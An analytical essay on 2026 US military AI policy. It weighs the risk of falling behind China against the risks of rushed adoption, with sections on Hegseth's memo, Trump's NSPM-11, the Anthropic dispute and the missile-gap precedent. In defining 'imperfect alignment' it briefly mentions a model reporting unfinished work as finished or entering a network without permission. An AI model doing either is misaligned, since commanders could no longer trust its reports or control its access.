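# Military AI and US-China talks: is falling behind a greater risk than the technology itself?

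## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

The falling-behind argument is that China taking the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) would harm the United States more than fast adoption of AI in the US armed forces will. The harms of fast adoption include accidents, strikes on the wrong target, and crises that escalate before anyone can step in. US defence leaders and officials outside defence have made the argument throughout 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the shortest version in June, and his words became the title of Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

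The worry about falling behind extends beyond AI. *US military supremacy* (Kim, 2026) reports that defence officials, members of Congress and arms makers at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 4 and 5 December 2026 agreed that the American military edge is under threat. President Trump asked Congress for a defence budget of $1.5 trillion, the largest ever. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, conceded that the US is no longer the world's preeminent military power. Most of the complaints concerned factories, procurement rules and bureaucracy, which faster AI development would do little to fix. AI also carries a risk that other military investments do not, because a targeting system that enters service a year early might harm its own side, unlike a shell factory that opens a year early.

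### What armed forces do with AI

Military AI means machine-learning systems that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning, command, cyber operations, weapons or administration. Much of it is routine, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists everyday uses such as forecasting when equipment will fail, sorting intelligence data and matching personnel to jobs by skill. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related investments.

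AI used closer to the fighting has improved greatly since 2019. In Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Gregory Allen, an architect of current US policy on military AI, says that a model in 2019 could count 20 people in a drone photo. He says a current model can also detect that none of them was there the day before and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range. It can then draft the intelligence report and recommend which aircraft or artillery within reach should strike. AI also makes some weapons cheaper by letting drones steer by camera images of the ground instead of more expensive guidance. By May 2026, the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East for the war with Iran.

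Armed forces buy much of this from civilian companies. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic has said the uses of its models include intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform.

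The consequences of an error differ across these uses. A bad maintenance forecast can ground an aircraft, while a bad strike recommendation can kill civilians. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), diplomats discussed only lethal autonomous weapons until recently, and the UN General Assembly recognised the wider range of military uses in late 2024.

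The Pentagon is the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an official "SI dialogue" is a dialogue about AI. Other writers use the phrase only for AI far beyond human ability. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. It uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI shapes sensing, decision and action. A kill web is a network that links many sensors and weapons so that any sensor can guide any weapon to a target. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Human control is a requirement that a person makes or can stop a given decision. Texts differ on which decisions it covers and how much control it requires.

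### Five premises

The argument sounds like one claim, but it rests on five, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. AI will decide military advantage. In the January 2026 strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicted that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called carrying out his own service's plan "not optional" in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Harvard students who debated the national strategy in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* found a weak joint here: the strategy takes for granted that leadership in technology turns into advantage in war. The war on Iran is the case to test that on.

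2. China is close, or gaining. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the US lead in frontier AI at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Yet Hegseth's memo also describes an existing American lead in military AI, and Bessent said in November that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These statements can all be true, since a lead in chips, a lead in models and a lead in fielded weapons are separate things. The test is the quality of the estimates, and the precedent is the missile gap of 1957 to 1961, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

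3. China will not slow down if the US does. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin described this as the common belief in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, and called it "complete BS". Neither the belief nor the dismissal is evidence. What Chinese officers and analysts write about the race is evidence, and so is China's conduct in talks.

4. A lost lead cannot be regained. Chris Brose, president of the arms maker Anduril, holds that AI which helps to build better AI would leave the laggard behind for good, a view that Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, took up. Formal models of technology races bear on this premise, as does the record of followers catching up.

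5. The risks of fast adoption are smaller, or the armed forces can fix them later. Hegseth's memo tells the Pentagon to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". How the Pentagon carries out that strategy, what went wrong in the war on Iran, and how AI models behave in simulated crises all test it.

The fifth premise's phrase "fix them later" doesn't apply to every risk. Engineers can repair a system that misreads an image, but some risks come from systems that work as intended. The think tank CNAS (2021) pointed to scholars in both countries who expect AI to speed up combat until people can no longer follow it. No software update removes that danger, because the buyer wanted a fast system.

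### The comparison as a calculation

Suppose all five premises are at least partly right. Racing still has to earn its keep, and the condition is simple to write down. Racing is worth it if

The argument that falling behind is the greater risk holds if developing military AI reduces the expected loss from falling behind by more than it increases the expected loss from a serious accident. The reduction is the cut in the chance of falling behind multiplied by the loss from falling behind. The increase is the rise in the chance of a serious accident multiplied by the loss from an accident.

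"Accident" here also includes errors and unintended escalation. The size of the loss from falling behind depends on whether AI decides wars and whether a lost lead is permanent. The chance of that loss before anyone speeds up depends on how close China is. How far racing can reduce that chance depends on China's reaction, and every term on the right-hand side depends on how safe hurried systems are.

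In this example, whose numbers are invented, falling behind does 100 units of harm and a serious accident does 150. Racing cuts the chance of falling behind from 20% to 15% and raises the chance of an accident from 5% to 8%. It prevents 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of expected harm and adds 0.03 × 150 = 4.5, so racing is slightly better than not racing. But if China speeds up in response, racing cuts the chance of falling behind by only one point, to 19%. It then prevents 1 unit of expected harm and still adds 4.5, so it is worse than not racing.

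| Invented example | No race | US races, China does not respond | US races, China speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling behind | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| Expected loss from falling behind | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Chance of a serious accident | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Expected loss from accidents | 7.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Total expected loss | 27.5 | 27 | 31 |

Falling behind is the greater risk in every column, but racing is still a mistake in the last one. The decision therefore depends on how much each risk changes when the US speeds up, not just on which risk is greater, which is the question officials usually ask. A large danger is a poor reason to race if racing barely reduces it.

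Someone who believes leads are permanent could reply that 100 units is far too low for a loss the US can never recover from. At 1,000 units, even a one-point cut yields a gain of 10, which is more than 4.5. The break-even figure for a one-point cut is 450. The argument therefore depends heavily on its fourth premise. But the other side can respond that an accidental war between two nuclear powers is not recoverable either, so 150 may be just as large an underestimate.

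The example also favors racing by holding the accident chance at 8% after China speeds up. A rushed Chinese system could misfire in a crisis and harm Americans too. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned of this shared exposure, saying the two countries risk driving all of humanity "off a cliff".

### The security dilemma

Whether China would respond is an empirical question, but the security dilemma is an old reason to expect that it would. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the best-known treatment of the idea, the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that a householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states rarely have such an option. Britain needed a navy large enough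 to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis used two games to show when states can escape the security dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter would most like to cooperate and share a stag, but any of them may chase a rabbit for fear that another will do so first, so all they lack is trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so trust alone is not enough, and defection is the only rational choice in a single round. Cooperation becomes possible if the rounds go on indefinitely. The US and China deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation more feasible, but someone who believes that a lost lead is permanent is in effect assuming that one of those rounds will be the last.

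In Jervis's account, the dilemma is driven most by the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does, but one that cannot must act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans argued over this when deciding whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates answered that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". According to Kim, Roger Zakheim, director of the Reagan Institute, urged bold investment at the Reagan forum to secure a "margin of safety", whereas the hydrogen bomb's opponents had seen such a margin as a reason not to rush.

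Jervis also cites a British army memo of 1903 that resembles the falling-behind argument. It considered whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but Britain would still be better off than if only Russia had a railway. The memo therefore concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither side builds, which Jervis said strongly biased the analysis. Proponents of racing in AI leave out the same case on the premise that China will not slow down, and the omission is harmless if that premise is true.

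Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive arms look different from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. It is a general-purpose technology, developed mostly by private industry. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Software that sorts satellite images can help a defender detect an invasion or help an attacker find targets, and a rival cannot easily tell which use its owner intends.

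### Slowing, limiting and talking

Restraint covers at least three policies, and the argument about falling behind applies much more strongly to some than to others. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat restraint as a single thing to support or oppose.

A country slows research when it uses a pause or a cap to build less capable models than it could, or to build them later. Thiessen attacked this when he wrote that a nuclear-style freeze would hand the advantage to Beijing. If the US slowed alone, it would be more likely to fall behind. The five premises apply in full, and anyone who proposes a one-sided pause has to answer them.

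Limits on military uses of AI prohibit particular applications without restricting research. A ban on all military AI is unlikely, according to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, but states might still regulate or prohibit certain uses. A country can also adopt limits on its own. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill that would require a person to decide when and how autonomous weapons launch, and would reserve any nuclear decision to the president. How much a rule like this weakens a military depends on the use it restricts. Keeping nuclear decisions with the president would not make American models worse and would probably reduce fighting power very little. But requiring a person to approve every shot against a swarm of incoming drones could lead to a lost battle.

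Talking while competing does not require either side to give up research or weapons. It usually takes the form of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or a notice of exercises, that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. One example is the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that such channels and dialogues would not restrain innovation on either side or change the balance of AI power, and that they come without enforcement or verification. In more basic work, American and Chinese experts who have met unofficially since 2019 drew up parallel lists of definitions so that each side would know what the other meant by its terms. The American list is Brookings'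 *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

In this calculation, a hotline does not change the chance of falling behind. It helps if it makes an accident less likely, or less likely to grow into a war. With the invented numbers, a channel that cut the chance of an accident from 8% to 7% would save 1.5 units. A hotline can work even if China is unfriendly, as long as China wants to avoid the same accidents. Representative James Walkinshaw made that case in DiMolfetta and Robles's *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (2026), saying that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do.

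Bessent, who called China getting ahead the biggest risk, sees no conflict either. In a November interview, he said that US labs must keep their lead, and he welcomed an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported.

Talks still carry risks. A rival may learn from an incident report where a country's systems are weak. A government may also file false reports, or use a dialogue to press for a slowdown the other side has refused. These risks are reasons for negotiators to be careful about what they disclose and promise, and they would apply even if China were ten years behind.

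## The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

Other officials have argued in interviews and speeches that falling behind is the greater risk, but Pete Hegseth turned that argument into orders. In his Department of War memo of 9 January 2026 to the Pentagon's senior leaders and top commanders, he told a department of three million people to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

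### What "imperfect alignment" can mean

Hegseth did not define alignment, and two meanings fit. In AI research, an imperfectly aligned model might report an unfinished task as finished, or enter a network without permission. In government offices, the word usually means that plans, budgets and policies agree with one another. Hegseth used forms of the word in two other places in the memo, both with the government meaning. He called his orders "aligned with America's AI Action Plan", and he wanted older guidance on AI to align with the new orders. The sentences around "imperfect alignment" are about adoption rates and cycle times, which also suits the government meaning.

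If Hegseth meant the office sense, he was telling officials not to wait until everyone agreed. The research sense would make it a much bolder order, to field systems that do not always do what commanders want. In practice the two readings have similar results. Hegseth also set up a board that can waive many of the department's requirements, and the Pentagon would find out that a model is misaligned through testing. An official who skips a test to save time therefore accepts the risk of misalignment, whichever sense Hegseth meant.

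### The reasons Hegseth gave and what he assumed

Hegseth's case for speed rests mostly on the pace of commercial AI. Companies keep releasing better models, so a department that takes years to approve software will always be fighting with old software. He wanted to exploit several American advantages: computing power, inventive companies, deep capital markets, and data from two decades of combat that no other military can replicate. He also expected engineers on fast projects to learn from each failure and correct their work.

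These are reasons to want speed, but they do not compare the two risks. Hegseth asked the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He did not describe an accident that imperfect alignment might cause, estimate how likely one is, or estimate how much harm a slower pace would do.

Hegseth's memo does not name China, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy". Its only claim about their current position is that the US leads them in putting AI to military use. It assumes that they are racing, that they will keep racing "for the foreseeable future", and that American speed will not change theirs. When Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas, he said that the US had been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable. Hegseth did not say whether the US leads despite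 this because the adversaries' effort is not working very well, or whether the lead is about to disappear.

The assumption about American speed matters most, because racing gains little if China speeds up in response. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on the department's progress but none on how rivals react to it, so the department could meet every target in the memo without learning whether the gap with China had widened.

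Hegseth also told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". In an actual war this is often sound. A commander who is losing soldiers today can see the harm in waiting, so he has a good reason to use a drone that hasn't been fully tested. In peacetime, a month of extra testing does harm only if war breaks out during that month, or if the delay grows into a longer one later. Telling officials to imagine a war ignores this difference and makes nearly any delay look too dangerous. Within two months the US was at war with Iran, but Iran was not a rival that might overtake it in AI.

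### Earlier versions of the argument

Pentagon leaders had complained about caution before. In 2021 Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that aversion to risk had slowed the department and that it treated failed tests as disasters instead of lessons. He was speaking mostly of weapons such as hypersonic missiles, and he wanted the department to test more often and accept failures.

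An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In May 2023 John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said he did not favour one because potential adversaries would not stop. His argument about China's likely behaviour addressed a halt to research, so one can agree with it entirely and still want the Pentagon to spend six months testing a finished system before using it with weapons.

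President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 paired competition with safeguards. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives its full title, which begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership" and ends with the "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of AI. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), says that companies could submit frontier models to a civilian standards body for testing and that the government pressed for shared international norms. The wish to stay ahead was therefore not new in January 2026, but Hegseth added a statement of which goal should give way when competition and safeguards conflict.

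### What Hegseth ordered

The Pentagon carries out the strategy through seven "pace-setting projects", meant to show the rest of the department how fast to move. Several involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Area | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
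| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give staff direct access to leading AI models |
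| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build AI agents for office work quickly and securely |

Hegseth set the same pace for Agent Network, where an error could kill people, as for an office agent, where an error might waste someone's afternoon. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month and give users a first version within six months. Each service, major command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow the same model.

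Project Grant could be risky even if the software works perfectly. Hegseth described it in one sentence, so what it involves is partly a guess, but "dynamic pressure" suggests changing military moves in response to what a rival does. A move that the US intends as pressure can look to the rival like preparation for an attack, which is the security dilemma again. Faster adjustments would leave both sides less time to clear up a misreading.

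The most demanding deadline is for frontier models. Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest ones within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. The department has already beaten that target at least once, integrating a version of Google's Gemini within four days of release, according to an unnamed Pentagon official cited in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Four days is too short to learn how a model behaves when an enemy is feeding it false data, though it may be enough for a tool that drafts letters.

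A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's wording leaves open whether he wants faster tests or fewer of them. He ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of items that includes authorisations to operate, which are the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network, and "test and evaluation and certification". A blocker to testing could be a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the testing rules themselves are the obstacle.

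Hegseth went further in the Texas speech, saying that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An operational risk is a danger to a mission or to the troops carrying it out, so Hegseth was classing slow approvals with hazards such as faulty equipment.

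Hegseth has described his approach to buying weapons in general as a trade. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, as quoted in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of defence procurement. Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that arrives late, costs too much or does not work. The trade makes sense if troops badly need the equipment and its faults show up early. It works less well for software that performs normally until conditions change, because without testing, troops may first discover its faults in battle. According to the analysis, falling behind is now the greater risk in defence buying, but the reforms will fail if they undermine testing.

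### Measuring speed and measuring reliability

Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to measure how fast projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. The office also ranks other AI efforts by "speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. The only benchmark he ordered for the quality of a model's answers is for "objectivity", which he raised while objecting to ideological tuning. He did not ask for error rates or counts of how often operators had to overrule a system.

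The office could define "mission impact" to include reliability. But project leaders know that stopping for an extra month of testing will lower their place in a ranking by speed.

In the Belfer Center's student debate in March, critics of the national strategy argued that winning a race is not a strategy unless governance, requirements and legal authority support it. Defenders replied that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk. They argued that moving first deters rivals, so it is better to act on an imperfect strategy now than to wait for a perfect one.

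Hegseth responds to concerns about reliability by arguing that the armed forces can improve a system while they use it. He wants AI in operators' hands, feedback "within days not years", and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. This argument has considerable merit, because soldiers find faults that laboratory tests miss, and a system can be obsolete by the time a long approval process has made it reliable. Usage figures are also a decent test of many everyday tools, because people stop using a program that keeps making mistakes.

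The method is much worse at catching rare errors. A hypothetical targeting aid might make a grave mistake once in every 1,000 recommendations. A unit that uses it 20 times in an exercise has about a 2% chance of seeing that mistake. The soldiers will probably report that the system works well, its usage figures will rise, and it will get more money. A force that uses it 1,000 times in the first days of a war should expect one grave mistake. An enemy who finds a way to trigger the error will also save the trick for a war, so peacetime use won't reveal it.

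Hegseth's 30-day target for new models also makes it harder to learn from use, which assumes that people will take into battle the same system they learned about. If the department replaces the underlying model every few months, some faults will disappear and new ones will appear, and nobody can be sure how much of the earlier record still applies. The department could handle this by running the same tests on every new model before releasing it to the troops, but that takes staff and time, and the speed rankings give project leaders no reason to spend either.

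The defenders have a stronger argument when they say that delay also kills. If a better drone defence arrives a year late, the deaths of soldiers who lacked it count as much as deaths caused by a faulty one. This argument holds for drone defences, where an enemy is already attacking and failures are easy to see, but not for all seven projects. A strategy that took both dangers seriously would set the pace project by project, according to how much harm an error could do and how soon anyone would notice it.

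### What Gen. Caine has said

Political appointees Hegseth, Bessent and Meink want the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and so does Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's highest-ranking serving officer. In April 2026 he called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do" in future warfare, according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). He said that most of his audience used a language model every day while Pentagon staff did not, and that he wanted the force to "become early adopters".

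Caine's reasons are more concrete than Hegseth's. He told an Air Force conference in September that American troops must assume autonomous systems will hunt them, Harper reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (2026). Caine pointed to Ukraine, where some small drones now use computer vision to keep flying at a target after jamming cuts their links. He said a new Russian recruit may survive only 20 to 30 minutes in parts of the front.

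This is strong evidence for quickly fielding drones and defences against them, but weaker evidence for the rest of the January strategy. The drones in Caine's example are cheap and do a narrow task, so they show little about whether the Pentagon needs each new frontier model within a month.

Caine also said that advantage will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first. He meant the speed of decisions in combat, whereas Hegseth's slogan, "speed wins", mostly referred to how fast the department adopts new tools. An army could have either kind of speed without the other. It could spend two years testing a system that then makes decisions in a second, or rush out a planning tool that nobody trusts enough to act on. Caine's point about combat is therefore not a reason to shorten testing.

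Caine shares Hegseth's urgency, but he has not publicly adopted the January memo's comparison between the risks of falling behind and of imperfect alignment. When he urged companies to accept "shared risk", in a speech covered by DefenseScoop's *Gen. Caine urges industry to lean more into ‘shared risk’*, he was asking buyers and sellers to compromise on cost, speed and experimentation, and he was not talking about unsafe AI. His clearest comment on escalation came earlier, in September 2025, when he said, "There's always the risk of unintended escalation," according to DefenseScoop's *Joint Chiefs chairman wants ‘global risk algorithm’ to help measure threats worldwide* (2025). He wanted advanced technology to help leaders anticipate that danger.

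### Trump's memo of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". He also claimed that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. But he did not repeat Hegseth's ranking of the risks, and he devoted far more space to testing than Hegseth did.

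Trump required agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and he defined each word. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working outside the conditions its designers intended. People can monitor and correct a controllable system. They can shape a steerable system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. If Hegseth's sentence is read in the research sense, Trump required something that Hegseth had been prepared to accept in imperfect form.

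Hegseth had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and must now review it every year. Trump also asked for standard methods of testing AI, a joint strategy for managing its risks, and a plan for a test range if Congress pays for one.

The timetable still favours adoption. Agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly, and the same 120 days to send the testing methods to the White House, where officials would have to review them before publication. On that schedule, faster purchasing starts before the common tests exist. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models had been in place since January.

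Readers of the June memo disagree about what it changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) finds only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. In his piece with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the actual policy but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen thinks Trump required both speed and safeguards, and cautions that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

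The wording of the memo supports Nguyen, but the Pentagon's shortage of oversight staff supports Horowitz's doubts. The office that has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, drawing on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That count came four months before Trump's memo, so it shows how few people were there to begin the work but not how well the Pentagon has followed the memo.

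Congress could give the safeguards more force. The armed services committees of both chambers put AI oversight into their versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, including teams to manage and assess models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS). Nguyen wants lawmakers to go further and write the assurance rules and the revised weapons directive into law. Hegseth's board can waive the Pentagon's own rules, but it could not waive these requirements once they were law.

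### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether the department would put speed first. In January Hegseth had ordered contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds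 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it. If falling behind is the greatest risk, banning one of the leading American developers makes little sense, and parts of the government acted as though they agreed. The NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, went on using Anthropic's Mythos model, and a recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament", ChinaTechNews reported. The Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by 1 September and then suspended the order. Hegseth can answer that a military cannot depend on a supplier who decides which missions its product will serve. But a model that refuses a commander's order is, from the Pentagon's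 point of view, imperfectly aligned, and Hegseth had told the department to accept that risk for the sake of speed. He gave up speed to avoid the same risk when it came from limits set by a company.

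## Estimates of Chinese military AI, compared with the missile gap of 1957 to 1961

Hegseth's strategy assumes that rivals are racing, and other officials say that China is closing in on the United States. Americans have badly misjudged a rival's strength before. Between 1957 and 1961, many believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as the US, when in fact the US had more. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who think China will win the AI race if the US slows down are misreading Beijing's capabilities.

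### Forecasts and launchers

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. US intelligence agencies responded in December with the forecast that began the missile gap controversy, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviets to have up to 10 missiles ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first 10, which could be as early as mid-1960.

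Americans feared a disarming strike. In the transcript of the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan explained that the US expected to have perhaps a few dozen long-range missiles in 1961 and to rely mainly on bombers. Several hundred Soviet missiles could have destroyed the bomber bases in a surprise attack and left the US too little to retaliate with. Moscow could also have used the threat of such an attack as blackmail.

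The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next few years, but too slowly. In August 1959 the CIA convened a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet tests since the previous November but learned of only 15, so it concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) recounts that the agencies accepted this conclusion but still forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. They had begun to count launchers because a missile could not be used in a war without one.

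The table compares three estimates with what the Soviets actually had. The figures for September 1961 come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the rest come from Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Air Force figure for 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
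|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The June 1961 figure was at least 12 times too high, which is in some ways worse because the agencies were describing that same month rather than making a forecast.

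The US intelligence agencies also disagreed with each other. In their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, published by the Office of the Historian, the director of the CIA favoured a figure of 400 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, which was still more than double the true number.

The disagreement narrowed because the evidence improved. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first usable film. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, that one mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. Photographs from that summer showed that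 many suspected sites had no missiles, but also revealed construction at two places nobody had suspected.

By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of a little more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. On that basis, every agency except the Air Force accepted an estimate of 10 to 25. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961.

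One official who took office with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told WGBH that they had already concluded by February or March 1961 that the idea of a missile gap was the opposite of the truth. McNamara gave reporters a background briefing on the subject early that year, and the row that followed was the Kennedy administration's first public embarrassment, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

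### Why the forecasts were too high

The agencies had almost no direct evidence that the Soviets had deployed missiles, and they found reasons to discount that lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam. Analysts could reply that the U-2 had not yet photographed large parts of the country. But CIA analysts had also asked American contractors what it takes to field 500 missiles, and calculated that the Soviets would need up to 500,000 construction workers. There was no sign of an effort on that scale. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief argued, correctly, that the missing signs were also evidence, and that his colleagues were overestimating Soviet deployment because they dismissed it.

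Parkinson and Potter argue that the agencies' main error was to assume that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, widely because they kept testing it. In fact Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The SS-6 was a good rocket and launched Soviet spacecraft for years, but it was impractical as a weapon because its fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed enormous support facilities.

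Where analysts lacked evidence, they relied on assumptions about Soviet capacity and motives. The February 1960 forecast ranged from what one factory could produce to what two could. The Air Force's intelligence chief added that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority, not just deterrence. In 1956, the fear had been that the Soviets would have 500 bombers by 1961. Kaplan found it odd that after CIA economists showed Soviet factories could not be building that many, the fear shifted to missiles but the figure stayed at 500.

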